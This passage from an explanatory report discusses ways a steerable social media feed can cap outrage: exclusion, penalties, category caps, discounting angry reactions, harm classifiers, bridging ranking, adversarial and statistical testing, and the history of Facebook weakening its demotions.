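Excluding a post before scoring is the strictest limit and works against every route of drift, but only for the posts it covers. Its mistakes are also the most severe, because a wrongly excluded post reaches no strangers. It therefore suits threats and dehumanizing posts but is too strict for jokes about a party's voters, which the third tier allows in limited numbers.

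It also matters when the platform excludes posts, because Facebook cuts its pool to about 500 posts before the main scoring. If a request for angry politics filled that pool with hostile posts and the platform then excluded 400 of them, only 100 would be left to rank. Excluding those 400 before the cut would let other posts take their places.

### Why a penalty alone is not a floor

A platform can leave a post in the pool and subtract a penalty from its score. With E for predicted engagement, V for fit with the request and w for the weight on the request, as before, the formula becomes

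score = (1 − w)E + wV − λh

Here h is the harm score and λ (lambda) sets how much it counts. Suppose a user asks for enraging posts and w = 0.8. A hostile post has E = 0.90, V = 0.95 and h = 0.9. A calm post has E = 0.30, V = 0.10 and h = 0.

| Penalty weight (λ) | Hostile post | Calm post | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.14 | Hostile |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.14 | Hostile |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.14 | Calm |

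The hostile post leads by 0.80 before the penalty, so λ has to exceed 0.80/0.9, or about 0.89, to put the calm post first. In the earlier example of "more local politics", the hostile post led by only 0.04 at the same w. If its harm score were also 0.9, any λ above about 0.044 would be enough. A penalty tested only on harmless requests can therefore work well for most users but fail for those who ask for outrage.

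The platform could make λ so large that nothing outweighs the harm penalty. E and V never exceed 1, so at λ = 1.2 a post with a harm score of 0.9 loses 1.08 and falls below every post with a harm score of 0. But classifiers rarely give harmless posts a score of exactly 0. A sharp but fair criticism of the council with h = 0.3 would lose 0.36, enough to put it below much duller posts. The penalty also only changes the order, so hostile posts would still appear once the system ran out of others.

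Facebook ran into this problem with a penalty that multiplied scores instead of subtracting from them. According to Nieman Lab (2021), which summarised a Washington Post investigation of leaked documents, the company could halve the score of a post that its algorithms classified as bad. A few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they could still top a feed with half their original score. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

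X has a milder rule for authors who post a lot. Each further post by the same author keeps less of its score, down to a minimum share, which the newsletter codepointer illustrates with 0.3 in *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*. If a platform treated hostile posts this way, each one in the example above would keep at least 30% of its 0.94 score, or 0.28, and would still rank above the calm post, which scores 0.14.

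Soft measures can still improve an ordinary feed. According to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the redesigned Bluesky feed in Brady's experiment contained about 6–7% less content involving group conflict, morality or emotion than the engagement-based feed. Piccardi's team moved hostile political posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. The figures measure different content, but they suggest how much the strength of a demotion matters.

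### Capping a category's share

Suppose a platform caps flagged posts at two in every twenty. The system fills the twenty places by working down the ranked list, skipping any flagged posts after the second. A user who sets w to 1 gets no more flagged posts than a user who sets it to 0.

The system has to limit hostile posts after scoring. X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, as PPC Land explains, so a post's score can't reflect how many hostile posts are already in the feed. Platforms already limit advertisements in a similar way. *Constraint-Aware Generative Re-ranking for Multi-Objective Optimization in Advertising Feeds* (2026) describes a system that looks for the best arrangement among those with at most K advertisements.

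Caps also suit the way some people judge their feeds. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought about the balance of the whole feed instead of judging each post on its own.

In mathematical terms, a cap is a constrained optimization problem:

maximize Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ

subject to Σᵢ hᵢxᵢ ≤ H and Σᵢ xᵢ = 20

Here sᵢ is the score of post i before any penalty, and xᵢ is 1 if the post goes into the feed and 0 if it doesn't. The system looks for the twenty posts with the highest total score whose harm scores add up to no more than H. If the harm scores are accurate probabilities, setting H to 2 allows an average of two posts over the line in each batch of twenty. The simpler rule, which allows up to two flagged posts, replaces hᵢ with 1 for every post above a threshold and 0 for the rest.

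The two versions of the limit fail in different ways, and a platform can apply both. Twenty posts with harm scores of 0.15 add up to 3 and break the first limit, although few people would object to any of them. The second ignores posts just below its threshold, so a threshold of 0.5 would allow a feed with twenty posts that each score 0.49.

A common way to solve such a problem is to replace the limit with a penalty for harm. The system subtracts λ from a post's score s for each unit of harm h, ranks the posts by the result, s − λh, and adds up the harm in the top twenty. If the total is above the limit, the system raises λ and ranks the posts again, and if the total is below the limit, it lowers λ. The value of λ at which the feed just meets the limit is called the Lagrange multiplier, and it shows roughly how much total score the feed would gain if the platform loosened the limit by one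 unit. If the feed meets the limit without a penalty, λ is zero.

A cap uses the same formula as the penalty, but the platform fixes the amount of harm and lets the penalty weight vary, rather than the reverse. In the examples above, the weight would be about 0.04 for the user who wants local politics and 0.89 for the one who wants to be enraged. A stronger request for outrage raises the weight, while the number of hostile posts stays the same.

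The penalty method works poorly when many posts have similar scores. If every hostile post scores 0.94 and every calm one 0.14, a penalty just below 0.89 fills the feed with hostile posts, and one just above it keeps them all out. The system then has to fill the last places by counting posts.

Finding the right λ for every visit also takes time. *Scaling up Ranking under Constraints for Live Recommendations* (2022) instead predicts λ from information about the user, and tests this on films and news articles. Predictions can be wrong, so a platform that uses them to enforce a floor should still count the flagged posts before showing the feed. The same paper gives more weight to items near the top, where people are more likely to see them. A plain cap of two hostile posts in twenty would allow both to take the first two places.

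With a cap of two hostile posts per batch of twenty, someone who scrolls through ten batches can still see twenty hostile posts, and refreshing the app might restart the count. The collecting stage also has to find at least eighteen other posts to fill each batch.

The most serious gap comes from posts that the classifier misses. Suppose a request for enraging posts brings in 1,000 candidates, 500 of which are hostile enough to be flagged, and the classifier catches 450. The 50 it misses fit the request far better than the calm posts do, so they could take all eighteen of the remaining places. The feed would then meet the cap even though every post in it was hostile. Limiting the sum of harm scores helps if the missed posts have middling scores, because two posts at 0.9 leave no room under a limit of 2 for one at 0.4. A platform could also lower the threshold for flagging posts whenever a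 user asks for anger.

### Limiting what the system learns from anger

Finally, a platform can limit outrage by changing how it uses records of past behaviour. Michael Bernstein, the senior author of the study of X users' values, told Stanford HAI that platforms treat an angry reply as a sign that the user wants more posts of the same kind (*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). A platform can give such reactions less weight or leave them out of the record.

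Facebook tried this with its "angry" emoji. The company had counted each emoji reaction as five likes, according to Nieman Lab, and in 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. When Facebook finally set the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and they were as active as before. These internal findings don't include a figure for outrage, but they suggest that a platform can stop rewarding one kind of anger without losing users' attention.

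Partly discounting these reactions may not be enough to change the ranking. In the earlier example of the gardener, replies to hostile election posts raised the predicted engagement for such posts from 0.30 to 0.60, above the 0.40 for gardening. If the system ignored those replies, the prediction would stay at 0.30 and gardening would rank first again after the request expired. If it counted them at half strength, the prediction would rise to 0.45 and the hostile posts would still rank first. The system would have to discard more than two thirds of the replies' effect for gardening to rank first.

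Under this rule, the platform should ignore only reactions that would promote hostile posts. It should still count hides, mutes and reports, because they are the clearest evidence that a user wants less hostility. The rule should cover everyone's reactions, not just the user's own, because other people's replies can also make a feed angrier.

Some people reply to hostile posts because they enjoy the fight, and a system that ignores their replies will underestimate how much they want to see such posts. They can still request them, up to the cap, though this is less convenient.

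### When recommendations change what people want

All of these limits act on particular posts or reactions, but recommendations may also change users' tastes. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) studied this possibility with a mathematical model in which a platform's filter keeps all harmful material out of its recommendations. At each step, the user either accepts a recommendation or searches on their own, and only searching can lead to harmful material.

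The platform tries to maximize the probability of a click minus λ times the probability of harm. If tastes never change, the penalty has no effect on what it recommends. Let q be the probability that a user who looks alone chooses something harmful. Then

P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × q

P(click) − λP(harm) = (1 + λq)P(click) − λq

Since q is fixed, the right-hand side is largest when the probability of a click is largest, whatever the value of λ. The platform could announce a heavy penalty on harm and still recommend exactly what it would have recommended without one.

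The result changes when people come to like what they consume. In the model, a list of numbers u(t) describes the user's tastes at time t, and each choice moves it a little:

u(t+1) = βu₀ + αv(t) + (1 − α − β)u(t)

Here u₀ is the user's lasting tastes, v(t) is the features of the item just chosen, and α and β set the weight of each. In this model, a harmless recommendation can raise the chance of later harm if it resembles harmful material. The best policy is to recommend items that users will accept and that also shift their tastes away from harmful material.

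Chee and colleagues tested the model on simulated users built from real film ratings. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "Severe" in any category, such as violence. Compared with a policy that treated tastes as fixed, planning for changing tastes cut the probability of a harmful choice from 7.1% to 5.5% for action films and raised the probability that users accepted a recommendation from 77.8% to 81.0%. For fantasy films, the probability of a harmful choice fell less, from 4.0% to 3.4%, and a simpler method that also allows for changing tastes did about equally well. But the researchers proved that the simpler method can fail very badly in other cases.

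If the model applies to outrage, a platform could exclude every post that calls people parasites and still lead users toward such posts by recommending ones that express milder contempt. But the model assumes that consuming something makes people want more of it, and someone who has seen political insults for a week may be sick of them. Deliberately steering people's tastes is also more intrusive than declining to recommend a post. A platform could use the idea more modestly by checking whether users who see many third-tier posts later search for second-tier ones.

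De Pasquale and colleagues warn that a one-time correction may not last, because the feedback that caused the problem continues. For fairness, they prefer long-term goals to a strict limit at every step. That works less well for limits that users cannot switch off, since a calm week could offset an evening of abuse. A platform could keep the strict limit on each batch of posts and add a long-term goal for the feed as a whole.

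| Limit | Routes of drift it helps with | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the request | Open requests for outrage, including copied ones | Harmless requests that bring up hostile posts |
| Excluding posts | All five, for the worst posts | Posts the rule doesn't cover or the classifier misses |
| Subtracting a penalty | Engagement choosing the angriest of several similar posts | Strong requests for outrage; topics with few calm posts |
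| Capping a category | All five, for the mix of posts | Missed posts; very long sessions |
| Limiting what the system learns | Reactions that outlast a request | Requests for outrage; topics that are already hostile |

### How posts get their harm scores

Platforms can score posts with a general language model or with a classifier trained on many examples that people have labelled. Several of the experiments on feeds used one such classifier, Google's Perspective. Its toxicity score predicts the share of readers who would object to a comment, not the chance that the comment breaks a rule, so engineers can't treat the sum of its scores as an expected number of violations.

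A language model can instead classify posts using a written definition of the category, so a platform can change its rule by editing the definition, without labelling thousands of new examples. The disadvantages are the cost of running a large model on every post and the risk that a new version of the model will apply the same definition differently.

Ghasemian and colleagues checked how well a language model identified conspiratorial or extreme videos. Two research assistants labelled 300 videos, and a third person settled their disagreements. Of the videos the model flagged, 62% belonged in the category (precision), and the model found 88% of all the videos that belonged (recall). The study's measure of political leaning agreed much more closely with human judgment (a correlation of 0.92).

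Part of the difficulty is that the category is hard to define. Before adjudication, the two assistants' agreement on what counts as extreme had a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If trained people disagree this often, no software can satisfy all of them. Contempt for a group of citizens may be just as hard to define, so a platform should measure how well its own reviewers agree before it blames the classifier.

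Classifiers can also make more mistakes about some groups than others. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive as tweets by others. The bias came partly from the people who had labelled the examples. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told it was probably in African American English.

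Political bias is harder to rule out. The YouTube data contained little conspiratorial or extreme material from the left, so the overall accuracy figures barely test whether the model would treat such material as strictly as its right-wing equivalent.

### Why most flagged posts may be harmless

Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when the posts it looks for are rare. Suppose 2% of a million posts exceed the limit, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless posts. It would correctly flag 18,000 posts and wrongly flag 49,000.

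| | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Over the line | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| Harmless | 980,000 | 49,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 67,000 |

Only 18,000 of the 67,000 flagged posts, or about 27%, are harmful, because harmless posts are so numerous that 5% of them outnumber all the harmful ones. The classifier also misses 2,000 harmful posts.

Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. If a fifth of the 300 labelled YouTube videos belonged in the category, a precision of 62% and a recall of 88% would mean that the model wrongly flagged about 13% of the other videos. On a platform where only 2% of videos belonged, the same error rates would lower its precision to about 12%.

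If the platform in the million-post example removed every flagged post, it would delete 49,000 harmless ones. Checking every flagged post by hand first, at one minute each, would take more than 1,100 hours. The platform could raise the threshold so that the classifier caught only 60% of harmful posts but wrongly flagged just 0.5% of harmless ones. The classifier would then miss 8,000 harmful posts, and about 29% of the posts it flagged would still be harmless, so removal still needs human review or much stronger evidence.

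A cap based on the same flags does far less damage. If flagged posts are spread at random, each batch of twenty contains about 1.3 of them, and a limit of two per batch pushes out only about 15% of flagged posts. Roughly 7,000 harmless posts would be pushed out of a batch and lose some reach, but they would not be removed and could appear in a later batch.

False alarms also become less common where the cap matters most. If half the candidates for an enraging request are over the line, a classifier with the original error rates is right about 95% of the time when it flags a post. It would probably do somewhat worse in practice, because the harmless posts among those candidates are often angry too.

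A platform can therefore use one classifier with several thresholds. Posts that score above the lowest threshold would count toward the cap, and the platform would stop recommending posts that score above a higher one. Posts above the highest would go to a person who decides whether to remove them.

### Rewarding posts that both sides value

A platform can use bridging-based ranking to promote posts that people on different sides value, instead of limiting hostile posts. X uses this idea in Community Notes (originally called Birdwatch), its system for adding context to posts. According to *Birdwatch* (2022), the bridging algorithm was better than a simpler method at choosing notes that people of different political affiliations found helpful.

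Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen tested bridging on ordinary arguments. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2024) gave the detailed results before the final paper appeared in 2026. In the first stage, 497 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six topics, including religion and content moderation. Posts that were more toxic attracted more votes, counting votes both for and against.

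In the second stage, 995 other people stated their beliefs, read three posts on each topic and stated their beliefs again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five rankings. Bridging showed the posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes. Personalised engagement showed people the posts that their own political side had upvoted most, while overall engagement showed the posts with the most votes of any kind. The intelligence-based ranking was meant to make people's beliefs more accurate by showing them posts that their opponents liked and their own side tended to pass over. The fifth ranking chose posts at random.

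Burton and colleagues measured agreement by repeatedly drawing groups of 100 people from each condition and checking how much the spread of each group's beliefs changed on the three topics without a factual answer. They then compared pairs of groups.

| Bridging compared with | How often the bridging group did better on agreement |
|---|---|
| Personalised engagement | 65% |
| Overall engagement | 38% |
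| Random order | 35% |
| Intelligence-based ranking | 33% |

Bridging did better than the ranking most like today's feeds but worse than showing posts at random. The researchers call this partial support for their hypothesis because they had decided in advance that beating any one alternative would count. The results varied greatly between topics, and neither alternative was best in every situation, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026).

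The formula may be part of the problem, because a post can have an even balance of upvotes without having many. A post that 10% of each side approved of would rank above one that 60% of liberals and 50% of conservatives approved of. Multiplying the two approval rates would avoid this, since the first post would score 0.01 and the second 0.30. The experiment didn't test that version, and it measured beliefs after three posts per topic, so it can't show what months of bridging would do.

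The personalised engagement feed produced the least agreement and the least accurate beliefs, yet its readers found the posts more insightful than readers of any other feed did. A platform that chose a feed by those ratings would have picked this one. That gives some support to limits that don't depend on users' ratings. It also shows why users might not accept a better feed. Lorenz-Spreen says there is little value in an algorithm that improves discussion in theory "if users just leave the platform".

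Bridging also avoids some of the problems with harm scores, because it can work from votes without any definition of outrage. But it doesn't set a maximum on outrage. Two opposing parties may both enjoy a post that insults a third group, such as immigrants or bankers, and a bridging formula would then promote it.

A user's request can outweigh a bonus for bridging, just as it can outweigh a penalty for harm. Suppose the platform adds b × B to each score, where B measures how well a post bridges divides and b is the weight on it. The calm post has B = 0.8 and the hostile one B = 0.1. When the user asks for local politics, the calm post is only 0.04 behind, so any b above about 0.06 puts it first. When the user asks to be enraged, b has to exceed 1.14 to put the calm post first. A small bonus can settle near-ties in favour of calmer posts, but a request for outrage still needs a cap.

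## Testing the limits and watching the feed after launch

Even a well-designed cap can fail. The classifier may miss sarcasm, an engineer may apply the cap to the wrong list, or users may word requests in unexpected ways. A platform can find some of these faults before launch by sending the feed thousands of trial requests. Other problems take months to appear, because people who post need time to learn what the classifier misses, and managers need time to see what the platform loses by keeping the cap.

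### Trying thousands of requests

Testers need to try ordinary, ambiguous and openly hostile requests. An ordinary one, such as "more local politics", shows whether ranking by predicted engagement brings up hostile posts that the user didn't ask for. An ambiguous one, such as "politicians being held to account", shows how the system interprets unclear wording. A hostile one, such as "show me why their voters are scum", is the hardest test of the limits that users cannot switch off.

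Carroll and colleagues trained their system on ten categories of film request, which make a useful checklist for testers because most adapt easily to social media. "Like Blade Runner but comedic" could become "like this account but angrier", and "more diverse than lately" could become "less polite than lately". Their system doesn't handle requests about the makeup of a whole feed, such as half one kind of film and half another, but testers should include these because a request like "make half my feed insults" conflicts directly with a cap.

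Testers should run each request with several user histories, since the feed depends on both the request and the history. They then record the share of outrage content in the first twenty posts and compare it with the share among the available posts on that subject. People should label at least a sample of the posts, because testers can't use the classifier that enforces the cap to find the outrage content it misses.

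Testers also need to look beyond the first twenty posts. Ruofan Ding, who worked on TikTok's recommendation engine until 2024, told the BBC that he began seeing more "borderline" posts that appeared only after users had been browsing for a while, according to a report that MyJoyOnline republished. In a thorough test, testers would therefore scroll through many batches of posts, reply to some hostile ones, let the request expire and then check the feed again.

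### Searching for a feed that breaks the floor

A fixed list contains only the requests that testers thought of. To look for other requests, testers can adapt an experiment in which Carroll and colleagues measured reachability, meaning how close a user can bring their recommendations to a chosen target.

The researchers picked random pairs of users from the MovieLens database and took the top ten films recommended to each. One user's list was the starting point and the other's was the target. They measured how alike two lists were with

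sim(F₁, F₂) = (ē₁ · ē₂) / (‖ē₁‖ ‖ē₂‖)

Here ē₁ and ē₂ are the averages of the number lists that represent the films in each feed, and a value near 1 means the feeds are very similar. A second measure, the number of films that the two feeds shared, was noisy because it was often zero.

In the experiment, the researchers first tried combinations of genre and decade filters and kept the one that came closest to the target. Then a language model acted as a persistent user. It compared the current list with the target, wrote a request, checked the result and tried again, up to three times. It repeated this process starting with all, some or none of the best filters switched on. The researchers kept its most successful request.

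Filters alone closed most of the gap when the two lists started far apart. Adding requests cut the remaining distance by up to about 45% for distant pairs and by about 30% for close ones. For example, if filters had closed 80% of a gap, cutting the rest by 45% would bring the total to 89%. These figures are for someone who can see the target and whose best attempt is selected afterwards. Most real users would do worse, but anyone testing a floor should imitate the most determined user.

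To adapt the experiment, testers would replace the target with a feed that breaks the limits, such as one with ten insulting jokes in twenty posts. The language model would rewrite its request and move the sliders for perhaps a hundred rounds instead of three. Similarity to the target can guide the search, but it can't show whether a feed breaks the limits. A historian's posts about propaganda may look very similar to the propaganda, so people would have to check the closest feeds.

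If the system counts flagged posts correctly, this search will mostly find hostile posts that the classifier misses. Engineers can add those posts to the classifier's training examples and add the successful requests to the fixed test set. A search that finds nothing does not prove that the limits hold, since a more inventive user might get past them. Testers should also check that the model wrote hostile requests, because some models refuse to.

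### What a clean test proves

Suppose every request has the same probability p of producing a feed that breaks the floor. The chance that n independent requests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 test requests produce no breaches, the true breach rate is below about 0.1%. It could be zero, but a platform that receives a million requests a day could still have up to about 1,000 breaches a day.

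| Requests tested without a breach | Highest plausible breach rate | Breaches this allows per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A single breach in 3,000 requests would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%.

The calculation works only if the requests are independent and resemble what users ask. If a language model rewords 300 requests ten times each, testers may learn little more than they would from the original 300. Results from the reachability search don't count toward the total either, because the model chose those requests for their chance of success.

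Even a representative sample can include too few of the users who matter most. If 1% of real requests are openly hostile, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them, and even if all 30 pass, the breach rate for such requests could still be as high as 9.5%. The platform should therefore also test 3,000 hostile requests separately. If all of those pass, the 10,000 hostile requests it receives each day would cause at most about ten breaches.

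### Holding some users back

After launch, the platform can keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old feed and compare them with users who can steer theirs. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes how platforms use such groups. The review came out of a workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute. Parts of it rest on private experience or leaked documents, so outsiders can't check every claim.

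Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before launching it, then judge a team's work over six to twelve months against a held-back group of users who didn't get the team's changes. The longer comparison can reverse the result. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, and after three weeks watch time was down by 0.5%. After three months it was higher than in the held-back group. Facebook instead gave some users a feed with fewer quality rules. After a month they viewed about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users.

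Both cases suggest that a two-week test can make a limit's drawbacks look larger than they are, though neither case specifically concerns outrage. The Facebook rules that mattered most covered clickbait and pages built to show advertisements.

The held-back group has to be random, because people who choose to steer differ from those who don't. But few people steer, which dilutes the measured effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few per cent of users touch any ranking control other than following accounts. If 3% of users steer and the outrage share of their feeds rises by five percentage points, the average across everyone who could steer rises by only 0.15 points. A platform could instead randomize people when they first open the request box, offering the feature to half and telling the rest that it isn't available yet, so that the comparison includes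 only people who wanted to steer.

Engineers should run experiments that withhold steering or the third-tier cap from some users, but they should keep the ban on threats in place for everyone. Lifting that ban for an experiment would expose other people to harm.

These comparisons also miss effects on both groups, such as authors writing more insults once steering gives them an audience. The platform could look for these effects by introducing the feature in some countries before others, but comparing a handful of countries would give a much less precise estimate than comparing millions of users.

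### The most exposed users

The average feed can improve while the worst feeds get worse. Suppose the share of outrage in the feed falls from 5% to 4% for 95% of users and rises from 20% to 35% for the rest. The average falls from 5.75% to 5.55%, even though one user in twenty now sees much more outrage. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change at YouTube that targeted the 5% of users who saw the most "unhealthy" content, instead of the average viewer.

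A platform that picks the most exposed 5% of its users before launch and follows only them may overestimate how much the limits reduce exposure. Some of those users were having an unusually bad week, so their exposure would have fallen anyway. Comparing them with the most exposed 5% of the held-back group, chosen in the same way, removes this error.

The platform should track comments as well as posts, because testing only the posts would miss a vicious argument beneath a calm video. Internal Meta research obtained by the BBC found 75% more bullying and harassment in comments on Instagram's Reels than in comments on its main feed.

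### Asking users what they saw

Surveys can find problems that classifiers miss, such as a remark that is abusive only because of who wrote it. Meta ran a continuing survey that asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had experienced bullying, inflammatory material or other problems in the past seven days. One platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works", and answers to specific questions like these shift more readily when ranking changes than measures of general well-being or polarization, which typically move by less than 0.05 standard deviations in one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, a platform needs about 6,300 answers from each group.

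The survey should keep the same questions throughout, because wording changes the answers. Participants in the workshop had often seen results differ significantly depending on whether they asked users about their own anger at a post or the anger it might cause in others. The survey should also ask how bad an experience was, since Instagram found in 2020 that, according to users' own reports, recent changes had made bullying less severe but not less common.

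Hides and reports give the platform more frequent evidence. A 2022 Facebook analysis found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet adding signals such as clicks on a post's "X" to the ranking reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%. Some people report posts to silence opponents, so platforms often limit how much any one user's reports count.

### Signs that a limit is failing

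| Failure | Sign | Innocent explanation to rule out | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts get past the classifier | Harm scores fall but complaints don't | Users now object to milder posts | People label random samples of what users saw, under an unchanged definition |
| The limit falls harder on one party or dialect | The platform demotes more of that group's posts | That group writes more posts that break the rule | Compare how often the classifier flags posts that reviewers consider harmless |
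| The system refuses acceptable requests without explanation | Users reword a request repeatedly or give up | Too few posts exist on the subject | Rerun the fixed test set after every model update |
| A software fault changes the feed | The mix of posts shifts on one day for everyone | A major news event | Compare the date with the log of code changes |
| Managers weaken the limit | Thresholds or penalties change after engagement falls | The old limit caught too many harmless posts | Record who approved the change and why |

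Falling harm scores are easy to misread as success. If authors replace "parasites" with a ladybird emoji that their readers understand, the average score drops but the insult remains. The ranking can have the same effect even if authors change nothing, because it lets through hostile posts that score low.

Ordinary faults can also affect what users see. In July 2026, X fixed an algorithm problem that may have brought more posts from accounts users didn't follow into the main feed, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026).

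### When companies relaxed their limits

The best-documented case of a company weakening a limit after engagement fell is Facebook's in 2020. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes how the company asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, then trained an algorithm to predict the "bad" ones and demote them. Users saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried a weaker demotion on a larger set of posts. The weaker version left more objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce use, and Facebook approved it. A spokesman said the company never changed the feed solely because of time spent.

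Concern about political effects can also lead a company to narrow a limit. Facebook built a classifier for "hate bait", posts that break no rule but draw many hateful comments. Two people told Roose and colleagues that the company used it only in groups, not on pages, after its policy team found that wider use would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, disputed this, though his account and theirs could both be true. He said the classifier could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that opponents could hurt a page by filling it with toxic ones.

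Facebook's emergency measures around the 2020 American election are better known, but its reasons for ending them are less clear. It made 63 of these "break glass" changes. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) summarises a leaked congressional memo that includes twelve of them. One reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the likelihood, as estimated by software, that it was hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 60% likely lost 60% of its reach. Facebook withdrew this measure in early December and restored it after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021.

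Another measure gave more weight to a secret quality score for news publishers. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", but Rosen said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent. Deccan Herald's *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources* reports that Facebook later confirmed the rollback. Some employees have said that the company dropped its safeguards to protect growth. Jackson reports that Facebook ended certain limits on groups after an internal study found that they reduced group growth too much for the harm they prevented. It kept others, including a ban on recommending groups less than 21 days old.

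The changes also complicated research. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% while the measures could have been in force. That period overlapped with the academics' test of a chronological feed on Facebook, which had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Part of that difference may have come from the temporary measures. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and their dates don't match exactly. The academics stand by their results. A platform running its own long comparison has the same problem if engineers change the ranking partway through without recording it.

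More recently, a former Meta engineer told the BBC that managers ordered his team to stop limiting harmful but lawful posts when the company was losing users' attention to TikTok. He said they gave the falling share price as the reason. Meta denies deliberately amplifying harmful content for financial gain.

A company may have good reason to relax a limit, such as finding that it suppresses many harmless posts. But if the company decides after seeing its engagement figures, it will easily find reasons to relax the limit. It could instead set out in advance what evidence would justify a change, require several months of data, and give the decision to someone whose targets don't include growth. Matt Motyl, a former Meta researcher, told the BBC that safety staff needed the Reels teams' agreement to launch protections, although those teams had an incentive to refuse.

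### What outsiders can check

Published code shows which steps a ranking system contains, but not necessarily what they do. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the code that X released in 2025 and listed 13 gaps, including missing models, label lists and settings. Without a label list, an outsider can see that a filter exists but not which posts it removes. In August 2026, X released more of the code that affects a post's visibility (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*), which may have closed some of these gaps. Publishing everything could also help people manipulate the system.

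Data from the platform can show what users saw, but companies control most of it. Bagchi and colleagues relied on a Facebook dataset that, as of 2024, the company had not updated since 2022. They also point out that platforms don't register major changes to their algorithms the way scientists register experiments in advance. A company that knew researchers were studying its feed could improve the feed until they finished. A public, dated log of changes to the limits that users cannot switch off would make this harder.

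Outsiders can also count what is publicly visible. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Such a count can show a rise, but not whether weaker rules, angrier users or the ranking caused it.

Researchers can use browser extensions to study a feed without the company's permission, as the audits of Twitter and X showed. For a steered feed, volunteers could share their requests along with the posts that followed. Researchers could also send the same requests from their own accounts, although 300 results without a breach would only put the breach rate below 1%. On Threads, Dear Algo requests are public, so anyone can study how often people ask for hostility. None of these methods shows what a phone app displays unless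 volunteers record their screens.

Appeals reveal mistakes that only authors are likely to notice. X's August release included a tool that shows people which labels on their account or posts might limit their reach. Authors need to know about a label before they can contest it, but they also need someone to review the decision. If reviewers reversed 40% of the demotions contested by one party's supporters and 10% of those contested by another's, the classifier would probably be making more mistakes on posts by the first party's supporters. But the two groups might contest different kinds of decisions, so auditors would also need to review a random sample of demotions that nobody appealed.
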